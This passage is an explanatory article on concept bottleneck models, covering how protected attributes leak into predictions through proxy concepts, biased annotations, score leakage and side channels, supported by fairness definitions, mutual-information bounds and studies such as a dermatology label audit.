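# Concept leakage in concept bottleneck models: how protected attributes pass into the final prediction

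## What is a concept bottleneck model, and why might it hide protected attributes?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that scores an input on a list of concepts people can name, then computes its prediction from those scores alone. A person can read the scores, see which ones drove the prediction, and correct any that are wrong. The list can leave out a person's face, sex and skin colour, so CBMs have also attracted researchers who want image classifiers to treat people fairly.

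Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, trained a CBM to identify the activity in a photograph. For one photograph of someone frying, the concepts that contributed most to the correct answer included "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". The cook's sex may also have affected the prediction, even though none of these concepts refers to it and a reader of the explanation would reasonably conclude that it played no part. A neural network computed the concept scores from the whole photograph, including the cook, so the scores can carry information that the concept names do not reveal. Researchers call this leakage, and the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists the leakage of protected attributes into predictions among the known problems of CBMs.

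### The two parts and how developers train them

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design's name and usual form. A concept encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into $k$ concept scores, $\hat c = g(x)$, and a label predictor $f$ turns those scores into the prediction, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. The paper's knee X-ray model scored each image on ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and used those scores to predict a four-level arthritis grade. Its other model identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The encoder is normally a large neural network, while the label predictor is usually small, often a single weighted sum per possible answer, so that a person can follow it.

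Training needs examples that carry both a label $y$ and concept labels $c$, the values that annotators gave to each concept. Two quantities then measure the model's mistakes. The concept loss, $L_C$, grows as the scores depart from the concept labels, and the task loss, $L_Y$, grows as the prediction departs from the true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and, separately, fits the label predictor to the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
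- Sequential training fits the encoder first, then fits the label predictor to the scores that the finished encoder produces.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a weighted sum over the training examples:

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept loss counts in joint training. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary neural network that is not trained to predict the concepts, and as $\lambda$ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. The choice of training method determines how far the concept predictor and the label predictor can adapt to each other. An independently trained label predictor learns only from annotators' concept values, while joint training lets the task loss change the concept scores.

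That freedom improved accuracy on the birds. The joint model misnamed 19.9% of them, compared with about 24% for the sequential and independent models and 17.5% for a standard network without a concept loss. On the X-rays, the three modes performed about as well as each other and the standard network. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, reports that no mode has prevailed since.

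### Soft scores, hard scores and interventions

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defines a soft concept score as a real number between 0 and 1, and a hard score as that number rounded to 0 (absent) or 1 (present) at a threshold of 0.5. Two X-rays with bone-spur scores of 0.55 and 0.95 give a label predictor different inputs if it takes soft scores, but the same input if it takes hard scores. Some models, including the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, instead pass on logits, the unbounded numbers from which the network would compute a probability. Continuous scores of some kind are clearly the most common in the papers that Knab and colleagues reviewed.

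In every form of the model, a user can overwrite a concept score and recompute the prediction, which is called a concept intervention. Knab and colleagues illustrate it with a model that classifies pictures of rooms. The model gives "bed" a score of 0.8 for a picture that contains no bed. When the user sets the score to 0.0, the prediction changes to the correct answer, "living room". In the X-ray experiment, replacing two of the ten scores with their true values cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When the experimenters replaced all ten, independent training gave the best results, presumably because its label predictor had trained on true values.

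An intervention changes a concept's score inside the model and nothing in the world. It tests how the prediction depends on that score. This is a large part of the appeal for anyone worried about fairness, because they can set a suspicious concept on the list to zero and see whether the prediction changes.

### Concepts without human labels

Annotating every training image for every concept is expensive. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removed that step, and Tong and colleagues built their activity classifier on a modified version of that method.

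The procedure first prompts the language model GPT-3 three times for each class, asking for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and broader categories that contain it. The resulting list is long and noisy, so filters delete concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too close in meaning to a class name or to one another, or not a good match for any training image. This still leaves 128 concepts for a ten-class dataset and 4,505 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

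The scores come from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors in a common space. The product of an image's vector and a concept's vector measures how well the two match. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a layer on top of an existing image network so that each output rises and falls with CLIP's match for one concept, and dropped the concepts for which this failed. Tong and colleagues used CLIP's matches directly. Both versions end with a label predictor trained with a penalty that makes most of its weights zero. In Oikarinen and colleagues' version, each class kept 25 to 35 nonzero weights, and the ImageNet model classified 72% of images correctly, compared with 76% for the standard network.

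Two features of this recipe matter for fairness. First, the score for "a stove" measures how well a photograph fits the words "a stove", and no annotator has recorded whether a stove is there. Second, none of the filters checks whether a concept is connected with sex, race or age. Newer work has changed little in this respect. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) sends GPT-4 two of the same three requests and keeps the same style of filtering.

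### Protected attributes and two definitions of fairness

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which a decision should not depend. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status as examples. A proxy is another feature that correlates with a protected attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, adopts the term "proxy capacity" for how well someone could reconstruct the attribute from the feature, and argues for judging a feature by its most revealing value instead of its average. For example, neckties are absent from most photographs of men and nearly all photographs of women, so the concept "necktie" reveals little about gender on average, but a photograph with a necktie almost certainly shows a man.

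Whether a decision "depends" on an attribute has more than one precise meaning. Write $A$ for the attribute, $Y$ for the true label and $\hat Y$ for the prediction. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the attribute, which for a yes-or-no decision means

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1).$$

Under demographic parity, a lender that approves 40% of its male applicants must also approve 40% of its female applicants. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) measures how far a model falls short by the absolute difference between the two approval rates, called the demographic parity gap.

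Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, makes the same comparison among people with the same true label:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Among applicants who would repay, the lender must approve men and women at the same rate, and likewise among applicants who would default.

The definitions conflict when the label correlates with the attribute. Suppose that in a set of photographs, a larger share of the women than of the men are frying. A classifier that made no mistakes would satisfy equalized odds, but it would fail demographic parity because it would predict "frying" more often for women. So a prediction that carries some information about sex is not by itself evidence of a fault in the model, because the true labels carry some too.

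### Measuring information

Mutual information puts a number on such statements. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(U;V) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\, \log_2 \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

If $U$ is the result of a fair coin toss and $V$ is an accurate record of it, then $V$ removes all uncertainty about $U$, and the mutual information $I(U;V)$ is 1 bit. If $V$ is instead the result of a separate, independent toss, $I(U;V)$ is 0. If $V$ records the wrong side 11% of the time, $I(U;V)$ is still about half a bit.

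Conditional mutual information, $I(U;V \mid W)$, is the information $V$ adds about $U$ for someone who already knows $W$. If two people each write down the result $W$ of the same fair coin toss, their notes $U$ and $V$ share 1 bit of information. But someone who already knows the result learns nothing about one note from the other, so $I(U;V \mid W) = 0$. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. If $U$ and $V$ are the results of two separate fair coin tosses, they share no information. But if $W$ records only whether they match, someone who knows $W$ can work out either result from the other, so $I(U;V \mid W) = 1$ bit.

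Both fairness definitions can be written in terms of mutual information. Demographic parity is $I(\hat Y; A) = 0$, and equalized odds is $I(\hat Y; A \mid Y) = 0$. *Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash, 2018) applies the equalized odds form to any intermediate variable on the way to the prediction, so it can also be applied to concept scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses the same notation to write what a CBM needs from its concepts to be accurate. The requirement is $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, which means that once the true concept values are known, the image adds almost no information about the label. A concept set that does not meet this requirement is incomplete.

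### The case for expecting fairness

The argument for CBMs as a fairness measure is better than it may first appear. The label predictor never receives the image. It works from the concept scores $\hat C$, and no computation on those scores can create information about the person that they lack:

$$I(\hat Y; A) \le I(\hat C; A).$$

If the scores for "stove", "kitchen" and "oven" carry little information about the cook's sex, the prediction can't carry much either, however the developers train the label predictor. The same holds for race and age at the same time, and nobody has to collect data on them. Tong and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because records of protected attributes are often missing, unreliable or expensive.

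There is also some reason to expect a well-trained encoder to ignore irrelevant information. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training, then shuffled the places for the test. The standard network had evidently learned to rely on the backgrounds, and its error rate was 63%, compared with 48% to 50% for the CBMs. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as a black wing, so the encoder sees it against many backgrounds and gains less from relying on any one of them. By analogy, one might hope that a CBM would ignore the sex of a cook, since stoves appear in photographs of both men and women and an encoder trained to detect stoves should gain little from using faces. But the experiment involved no people, and Koh and colleagues warn that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make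 a model more robust.

### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

Tong and colleagues describe their approach as a form of fairness through unawareness, the policy of keeping the protected attribute out of the decision. Hardt and colleagues call this policy ineffective because of "redundant encodings", other features from which a model can predict the omitted attribute. Sharma gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples in lending. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) makes the same point about hiring, where a résumé without gender or ethnicity may still include an address.

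Removing the obvious proxies doesn't solve the problem either, because features that reveal little individually can reveal a lot together. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example. If fifteen yes-or-no features each match a person's sex only 60% of the time, with independent errors, a simple majority vote among them is right about 79% of the time, and a label-free CBM may have thousands of concepts.

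Photographs contain many such features. For *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell images of people labelled male from images of people labelled female in two widely used collections, COCO and OpenImages, while hiding more and more of each picture. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random pair of images, one from each group, in the right order; guessing gives 50%. With the whole image visible, the AUC was 93.4% in COCO. With a rectangle covering the entire person, it was still 70.8% in COCO and 63.0% in OpenImages. Classifiers given only the average red, green and blue values of each picture reached 58.0% and 59.1%, respectively. Meister and colleagues suggest that many of the men stand on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up.

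These classifiers used pixels rather than concept scores, so the figures do not measure how much information about gender would pass through a bottleneck. The labels record how annotators or caption writers perceived people, and Meister and colleagues note that visual cues of this kind need not lead to unequal performance. Still, in these collections the surroundings alone are enough to guess a person's gender well above chance, and a CBM for activities is meant to keep surroundings such as stoves, kitchens and sports fields.

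A CBM also excludes protected attributes less thoroughly than a lender who deletes the column for sex from a spreadsheet before any computation begins. Only the CBM's label predictor works without the image. The concept encoder receives every pixel, including those showing the face, so the inequality above protects the cook only to the extent that the encoder's scores leave out information about the protected attribute.

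## By which routes can a protected attribute reach the prediction?

A cook's sex can reach the prediction "frying" by four routes. A concept on the list may correlate with sex, as "necktie" does. Annotators may have judged a concept differently for men and women. The encoder may put information about sex into the score for another concept, such as "stove". Or the model may have a direct connection from the image to the label predictor that bypasses the concepts.

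An auditor who has a CBM's concept labels and a record of each person's sex can find proxy concepts and group-dependent labels by counting how often each concept occurs among men and among women. Attribute leakage and side channels don't affect the concept labels, so the auditor can't detect them by examining those labels.

### Proxy concepts

A proxy concept would pass on the attribute even if every concept label were correct and the encoder made no mistakes. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) trained models to predict whether a person is young, using CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. One model put a large weight on the concept "gray hair", which was appropriate because the task was to predict age. In a model that screens job applicants, the same concept would bring in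 age just as effectively, and anyone could see it on the model's list of concepts.

Other cases are harder to classify. When Tong and colleagues trained a label-free CBM to predict gender, the concepts with the largest weights included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay" and "a mat". Clay may appear more often with one gender in their photographs, or the score for "clay" may reflect something besides clay. Without human labels for clay, it is hard to tell which.

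### Concept labels that depend on the group

Annotators can also create a correlation that the pictures do not contain. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, looked for such a correlation in labels of happy faces. Psychologists define a happy expression by two muscle movements, raised cheeks and raised lip corners, which software can detect. Chen and Joo first checked that their software was about equally accurate for men and women, then compared faces that showed the same movements.

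In a set of 91,793 faces from the web, annotators called 87% of the women and 80% of the men happy when both movements were present, and 77% of the women and 66% of the men when only the lip corners were raised. Two sets of laboratory photographs showed no significant difference between women and men, possibly because experts had vetted them.

A classifier trained on the web labels learned the difference between the sexes in those labels. Chen and Joo tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36% of the women and 36% of the men were happy, and it classified 39% of the women and 33% of the men as happy. When they changed some of the training labels to remove that difference, the gap fell from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5. The classifier was not a CBM, but "smiling" is one of the concepts in CelebA, and a concept encoder learns from its labels in the same way.

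### Attribute leakage

Attribute leakage, in the strict sense, is information about the attribute that is in the concept scores but not in the concept labels. Suppose stoves appear equally often in photographs of men and of women, so the "stove" label carries no information about sex. When a stove is present, the encoder outputs 0.9 for a woman and 0.8 for a man. When there is no stove, it outputs 0.2 for a woman and 0.1 for a man. Rounded at 0.5, every score matches its label, so concept accuracy is perfect. Yet the person's sex can always be determined from the score. If the label predictor outputs "frying" only when the score exceeds 0.85, it will never predict "frying" for a man.

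In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) looked for leakage in real photographs. Like most studies of leakage, theirs concerns the task label. For CelebA, however, they used gender as the label and the other 39 annotated attributes as concepts, so task leakage and attribute leakage are the same in that experiment.

One study compared how well a simple linear classifier could guess gender from the concept scores and from the human labels for the same concepts. It started with the concept least correlated with gender, added the others one at a time, and averaged the scores' advantage over the labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.41 for a standard CBM trained on human labels, and ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 for four models that relied on image-text or vision-language models instead. In the standard CBM,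 "big lips" and "bald" appeared to add the most to this advantage.

Part of this advantage may arise because one concept's score carries information about another. For instance, the score for "smiling" might reflect lipstick, which the full set of human labels already records. But in every model the scores kept some advantage when all 39 concepts were included, so they seem to have held information about gender that a linear classifier could not get from the labels. This can happen without training on gender. One of the models, LaBo, uses CLIP's image-text matches directly as its scores, so the gender labels did not influence them, and its result was still 0.42.

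### Side channels

A side channel is a deliberate addition to the design. When the concept list is too short to predict the label well, developers can let the label predictor receive something else computed from the image. Debot and Marra describe several versions:

- A concept residual model gives the label predictor an extra vector of unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores.
- A hybrid post-hoc CBM adds one number, computed from the image, to the result that it gets from the concepts.
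- A concept embedding model computes two vectors from the image for each concept, $z_{i,1}$ and $z_{i,2}$, and uses the concept score $\hat c_i$ to mix them: $z_i = \hat c_i z_{i,1} + (1-\hat c_i) z_{i,2}$.

The concept embedding model gives the label predictor a whole vector for "stove", where an ordinary CBM would supply one number. It is the easiest to mistake for an ordinary CBM because every vector belongs to a named concept. A user who sets the score to zero only selects the concept's other vector, which the encoder computed from the same photograph and which can therefore also carry information about the cook.

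Debot and Marra measured how often a model's prediction stayed the same when they replaced the side channel's content with something that did not depend on the image. Models trained only for accuracy relied substantially on the side channel, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, which are enough to compute the sum.

A model's accuracy is little help in identifying the route. Debot and Marra's CelebA model for "young" was 84.75% accurate when they penalised use of the side channel and 84.94% accurate when they didn't. With the penalty, the model put large weights on named concepts such as "gray hair", whereas without it, many of the largest weights were on unnamed numbers. Information about a person's age reached the prediction in both cases, but users could see much of how it got there only in the penalised model. Debot and Marra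 did not test whether a side channel carries a protected attribute into a prediction about something else.

### An upper bound on what gets through

A short derivation bounds how much information about the attribute can reach the prediction in a CBM without a side channel. The label predictor uses only the concept scores, so the data-processing inequality gives the first step, $I(\hat Y; A) \le I(\hat C; A)$.

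Next, imagine someone who has both the scores and the concept labels. That person knows at least as much about the attribute as someone who has only the scores:

$$I(\hat C; A) \le I(\hat C, C; A).$$

Finally, the chain rule for mutual information splits the right-hand side into what the labels reveal and what the scores add for someone who already knows the labels:

$$I(\hat C, C; A) = I(C; A) + I(\hat C; A \mid C).$$

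Together, these give

$$I(\hat Y; A) \le I(\hat C; A) \le I(C; A) + I(\hat C; A \mid C).$$

The term $I(C;A)$ covers proxy concepts and group-dependent labels, and the term $I(\hat C; A \mid C)$ is attribute leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz et al., 2025) defines task leakage as $I(Y; \hat C \mid C)$, the same expression with the label $Y$ in place of the attribute $A$.

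In the stove example, if half the cooks are women, $I(C;A)$ is 0 and $I(\hat C; A \mid C)$ is 1 bit, the most possible for an attribute with two values. The prediction can carry less information about sex than this bound allows. If half the photographs of each sex contain a stove, the prediction from the rule "frying above 0.85" carries about 0.31 bits, because a negative prediction could mean a man, or a woman whose photograph has no stove.

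The leakage term also includes plain mistakes. If an encoder with hard scores misses more stoves when a man is cooking, its scores reveal something about sex that the labels do not, even though each score is only 0 or 1. And because the label predictor uses nothing but the scores, every term can be conditioned on the true label $Y$:

$$I(\hat Y; A \mid Y) \le I(C; A \mid Y) + I(\hat C; A \mid C, Y).$$

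If both terms on the right are zero, the model satisfies equalized odds.

The same argument separates proxies from group-dependent labels, at least on paper. Write $C^*$ for what is really in the picture, as opposed to what an annotator recorded. Then

$$I(C; A) \le I(C^*; A) + I(C; A \mid C^*).$$

Here $I(C^*;A)$ measures true proxies, and $I(C;A \mid C^*)$ measures how far the labels depend on the group when the content is the same. Chen and Joo's definition of unbiased annotation in effect requires $I(C;A \mid C^*)$ to be zero, with muscle movements standing in for $C^*$. Few concepts have such a stand-in, so an auditor can usually measure $I(C;A)$ but can't split it into its components.

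A label-free CBM has no human labels to serve as $C$. Suppose CLIP gives "a stove" a higher score when a woman is in the picture. This is leakage if $C$ is the labels a careful person would have assigned, but a group-dependent label if $C$ is CLIP's own matches, which the encoder may have learned to copy. The choice matters because the two sets of labels can differ considerably. For the CelebA concepts, Debole and colleagues found that labels derived from CLIP averaged 58% precision and 65% recall against the human ones.

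With a side channel, the first step of the derivation fails. The label predictor then also receives $Z$, the content of the side channel, and the correct limit is

$$I(\hat Y; A) \le I(\hat C; A) + I(Z; A \mid \hat C).$$

The prediction could depend on sex even if the scores contained no information about it. The original bound holds again if the label predictor is given a value of $Z$ that does not depend on the image, as in Debot and Marra's test.

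### When leaked information changes decisions

Leaked information can sit in the scores without affecting anyone. For a label predictor to learn to use it, three conditions must hold:

1. The attribute is readable from the input: $I(X;A) > 0$.
2. The scores pass it on, beyond what the concept labels reveal: $I(\hat C; A \mid C) > 0$.
3. The attribute helps to predict the label in the training data once the concepts are known: $I(Y; A \mid C) > 0$.

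Photographs of people usually meet the first condition, and so do many medical images. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied neural networks that detect disease in chest X-rays, eye images and skin images. These were ordinary networks, not CBMs. They froze each network's internal features and trained a new final layer to predict the patient's characteristics from them. On the X-rays, the features contained substantial information about age, race and sex. Earlier networks had predicted such characteristics from medical images far better than radiologists can, so a doctor cannot judge by looking at an X-ray what a concept encoder might get from it.

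The third condition is the least obvious. Suppose that a set of training photographs contains equal numbers of men and women, and every photograph shows a stove, an oven and a pan. The label is "frying" for 70% of the women and 40% of the men. A label predictor that receives only the concepts does best by always predicting "frying", which is right 55% of the time. If the concept scores also reveal sex, it can predict "frying" for women and something else for men, which is right 65% of the time. Training favors the more accurate predictor, even though it turns a difference of 30 percentage points between women and men in the labels into a difference of 100 points in the predictions.

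Even with a complete concept set, where sex would add nothing to the true concept values, it can still help the label predictor, which works from imperfect scores. If the encoder often misses pans held by men, for example, knowing the cook's sex helps to correct for that. A leaky score can also change a close decision, whether or not the leak improved the label predictor's accuracy in training. In the stove example, women's scores run 0.1 higher than men's, so a label predictor that gives "stove" a positive weight will favour "frying" slightly more for women.

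Yang and colleagues note that a model which encodes an attribute does not necessarily use it, so they compared many networks trained with different settings. Networks whose features revealed more about a characteristic tended to have larger differences between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising a healthy X-ray, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. However, some training settings may have increased both the encoding and the group differences without one causing the other.

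### The SkinCon audit

Group-dependent concept labels can get into a CBM more easily than leakage can. The encoder is trained to reproduce these labels, so it learns any dependence on the group that it can detect from the image, whether or not this helps to predict $Y$. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, October 2026) is an audit that traced such a pattern from a medical dataset into a trained model.

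The dataset, SkinCon, contains 3,230 photographs of skin conditions, which dermatologists labelled for 48 clinical concepts. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which left 2,217 photographs, of which 1,176 show light skin and 242 show dark skin. They then compared light and dark skin within the same disease, since some diseases may be more common in one group. For each concept $k$ they fitted

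$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(C_{ik} = 1) = \alpha_{k,d(i)} + \beta_k D_i,$$

where $D_i$ is 1 if photograph $i$ shows dark skin and 0 if it shows light skin, and every disease $d$ has its own baseline $\alpha_{k,d}$. The quantity $e^{\beta_k}$ is an odds ratio, the odds that a dark-skin photograph has the label divided by the odds for a light-skin photograph of the same disease. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

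For erythema (reddening of the skin), the ratio was 0.17 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.23). If dermatologists marked erythema in half of the light-skin photographs of a disease, this ratio implies that they marked it in about 15% of the dark-skin ones. Labels for unusually dark patches (hyperpigmentation) and unusually pale patches (hypopigmentation) were much more common on dark skin. Papules and scale, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

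| Odds ratio, dark against light skin | Erythema | Hyperpigmentation | Hypopigmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' labels | 0.17 | 6.19 | 4.50 |
| The same, with duplicates kept | 0.16 | 5.57 | 3.55 |
| The same, with a second set of skin-type records | 0.14 | 9.93 | 6.28 |
| Model's predictions, rounded to present or absent | 0.17 | 8.94 | 4.37 |

Li and colleagues then trained a concept model on these labels and applied it to photographs outside the training set. They never gave it the patients' skin type, yet its erythema scores had an odds ratio of 0.25, a somewhat weaker association than the 0.17 in the labels. When they rounded the scores so that the model predicted erythema as often as the dermatologists had marked it, the ratio was again 0.17. The model must have picked up the pattern from the photographs, possibly from skin colour itself.

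Three detectors of labelling errors were worse at finding likely omissions of erythema in SkinCon than a baseline that ignored the photographs. To test them, Li and colleagues took 643 photographs labelled as free of erythema and checked captions that other dermatologists had reviewed. In 188 cases the caption mentioned redness, which suggests an omission. The detectors ranked the photographs by how suspicious the label looked, with AUCs of 0.65, 0.63 and 0.48, where guessing gives 0.50. The baseline used only how often erythema is labelled for that disease in SkinCon, and scored 0.72.

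All three detectors depend on a model trained on the suspect labels, so they tend to miss omissions that the model has learned. In a further test, one detector flagged the label "erythema present" about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and flagged "erythema absent" about half as often. An auditor who changed the flagged labels would have widened the difference between dark and light skin.

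The meaning of the odds ratios is less clear. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so Li and colleagues think missed signs are the most plausible reason for the erythema result. They tried to confirm this by taking photographs labelled as free of redness and checking whether the captions mentioned it more often for dark skin. Only 109 photographs were suitable, and the result was inconclusive. The dermatologists who wrote the captions had also worked from the photographs, so they may have missed the same signs. The pigmentation results may partly reflect a real difference, because inflammation more often leaves dark patches on darker skin. In that case pigmentation is at least partly a true proxy, and the audit cannot show how much of $I(C;A)$ comes from each route.

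The study also used only one model and one dataset, which had few dark-skin photographs. Photographs of the same disease may differ in stage or treatment. Dermatologists may also mention redness because they expect it with a particular disease, which may have given the baseline an unfair advantage over the detectors.

The audit reveals a problem for explanations and corrections. The model will list erythema less often for patients with dark skin, and a clinician who reviews the concepts from the same photograph may not notice that anything is missing. Because the audit tested concept predictions and not final diagnoses, it does not show that patients with dark skin would receive worse diagnoses. Nor does it show attribute leakage, because the model's scores depended on skin tone about as much as the labels did. The model was a type of concept embedding model, so its diagnoses could also have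 depended on skin tone through the vectors, but nobody checked this.

### Where the claim about protected attributes comes from

Some citations overstate the evidence for attribute leakage. The May 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states that protected attributes can leak into the predictions of CBMs, and cites Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, for this claim. The main text of the 2022 paper does not discuss protected attributes or fairness. It defines leakage as unintended information about the label, and mostly covers ways to prevent it without losing accuracy.

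Its experiments would not have revealed attribute leakage either. One used the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. The other used hospital records to predict a warning score from patients' vital signs, with concepts such as "severe fever", but Havasi and colleagues did not report results by sex, race or age.

Tong and colleagues similarly state that leakage includes information on sensitive attributes. They cite Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, for the existence of leakage, but its abstract makes only the general claim that learned concepts "encode information beyond the pre-defined concepts".

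We can reasonably infer that this information could include a person's sex or race, which the bound allows. But results on birds and vital signs can't show how often this happens or whether it changes decisions. Debole and colleagues' CelebA results are more relevant, although gender was the label their models had to predict. Tong and colleagues' own experiments are more relevant than the paper they cite, because they measured how much a CBM's predictions revealed about gender when its task was to recognise activities.

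## How does a concept score come to carry more than its concept?

A concept label for "stove" is either 0 or 1, but a soft score can take any value in between. That score depends on the whole photograph, so it can carry information about the cook even when developers have trained the encoder only to detect stoves.

### Scores as distances

The simplest concept encoder multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

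$$\hat c = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The inputs that score 0.5 form a flat boundary between "absent" and "present", called the decision surface. An input's distance from this surface is $|w^\top x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$, and the score gets closer to 0 or 1 as this distance grows. A soft score therefore reflects both the input's side of the surface and its distance from it, which gives some information about where the input lies relative to the others, while a hard score gives only the side. The last layer of a deep encoder typically works the same way, using features that earlier layers have computed from the image.

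Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a small dataset that isolates the effect. It has four clouds of points in a plane, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present in the upper two clouds and absent in the lower two. The task labels, from bottom to top, are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. But if the encoder's weight vector points straight up and has length 1, the four centres get scores of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and each cloud has its own range of scores. A label predictor that looked up the three training points with the most similar scores was right 86% of the time with soft scores and 50% with hard ones.

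This is task leakage, but sex can enter a score in the same way. Suppose photographs of women differ from otherwise similar photographs of men by a vector $d$ in the encoder's features. The weighted sum for "stove", with weights $w$, then differs between the two groups by $w^\top d$. This difference is zero only if $w$ and $d$ are perpendicular, which standard concept encoder training does not require.

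### Parity from two missing digits

In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed how much information such distances can carry. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The model had two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", but neither the training nor the test images included any 4s or 5s, so every concept label was "absent". Half of the remaining digits were odd, so a label predictor that received the concept labels would be right only 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

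In sequential training, the encoder learned its two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", before parity was introduced. A label predictor trained on the two concept scores still predicted parity with 69% accuracy. The scores correlate with an image's position along the main direction in which the images vary (−0.72 for "is 4" and −0.67 for "is 5"), and that position alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

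Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits and got 67% with soft scores and 51% with hard ones.

Anyone who inspected the label predictor's weights in the parity experiment might conclude that 4s and 5s mattered to the task, although the dataset contained neither. Something similar may explain why "clay" had a large weight in Tong and colleagues' gender classifier.

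### Random concepts and hard scores

A concept score can carry extra information even when the concept has no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and divided the space of possible images with randomly placed flat surfaces. Each surface defined a "concept" that was true for images on one side and false for images on the other. They then used these concepts to predict whether each digit was odd or even.

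| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99%, so 100 meaningless soft scores preserved most of what the images reveal about parity.

The hard values also became more useful. Each one only places an image on one side of a surface, but many together confine it to a small region. $k$ hard scores can carry up to $k$ bits, while an attribute with two values needs only 1 bit.

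Researchers disagree about whether information carried by rounded, or "hard", scores counts as leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues suspect that leakage may affect any form of score. Lockhart and colleagues consider rounding a complete cure, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats independently trained models with hard scores as free of leakage by definition. If every rounded score matches its concept label, any information the scores carry about the protected attribute was already in the labels. The concepts are then jointly a proxy for the attribute, and $I(\hat C; A \mid C)$ is zero. But real encoders make mistakes. A model with 112 concepts and 95% concept accuracy gets five or six of them wrong for a typical photograph. If the mistakes differ between men and women, even hard scores leak information.

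### Joint training

In the parity experiment, leakage occurred although nothing in the encoder's training encouraged it. Joint training can encourage it, because each training step adjusts the encoder to lower the sum of the task loss and $\lambda$ times the concept loss. Suppose a photograph contains a stove and the encoder gives "stove" a score of 0.95. Under cross-entropy, the usual concept loss for yes-or-no concepts, the loss for this score is $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$. For a score of 0.85, it would be 0.16. If the lower score reduces the task loss by more than $0.11\lambda$, it also reduces the total loss, so joint training moves the encoder towards it. Both scores round to "present", so concept accuracy stays the same.

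In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues. They trained each model with only one of the ten clinical concepts, and compared it with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from that concept's true value.

| Typical error in the grade | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
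| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
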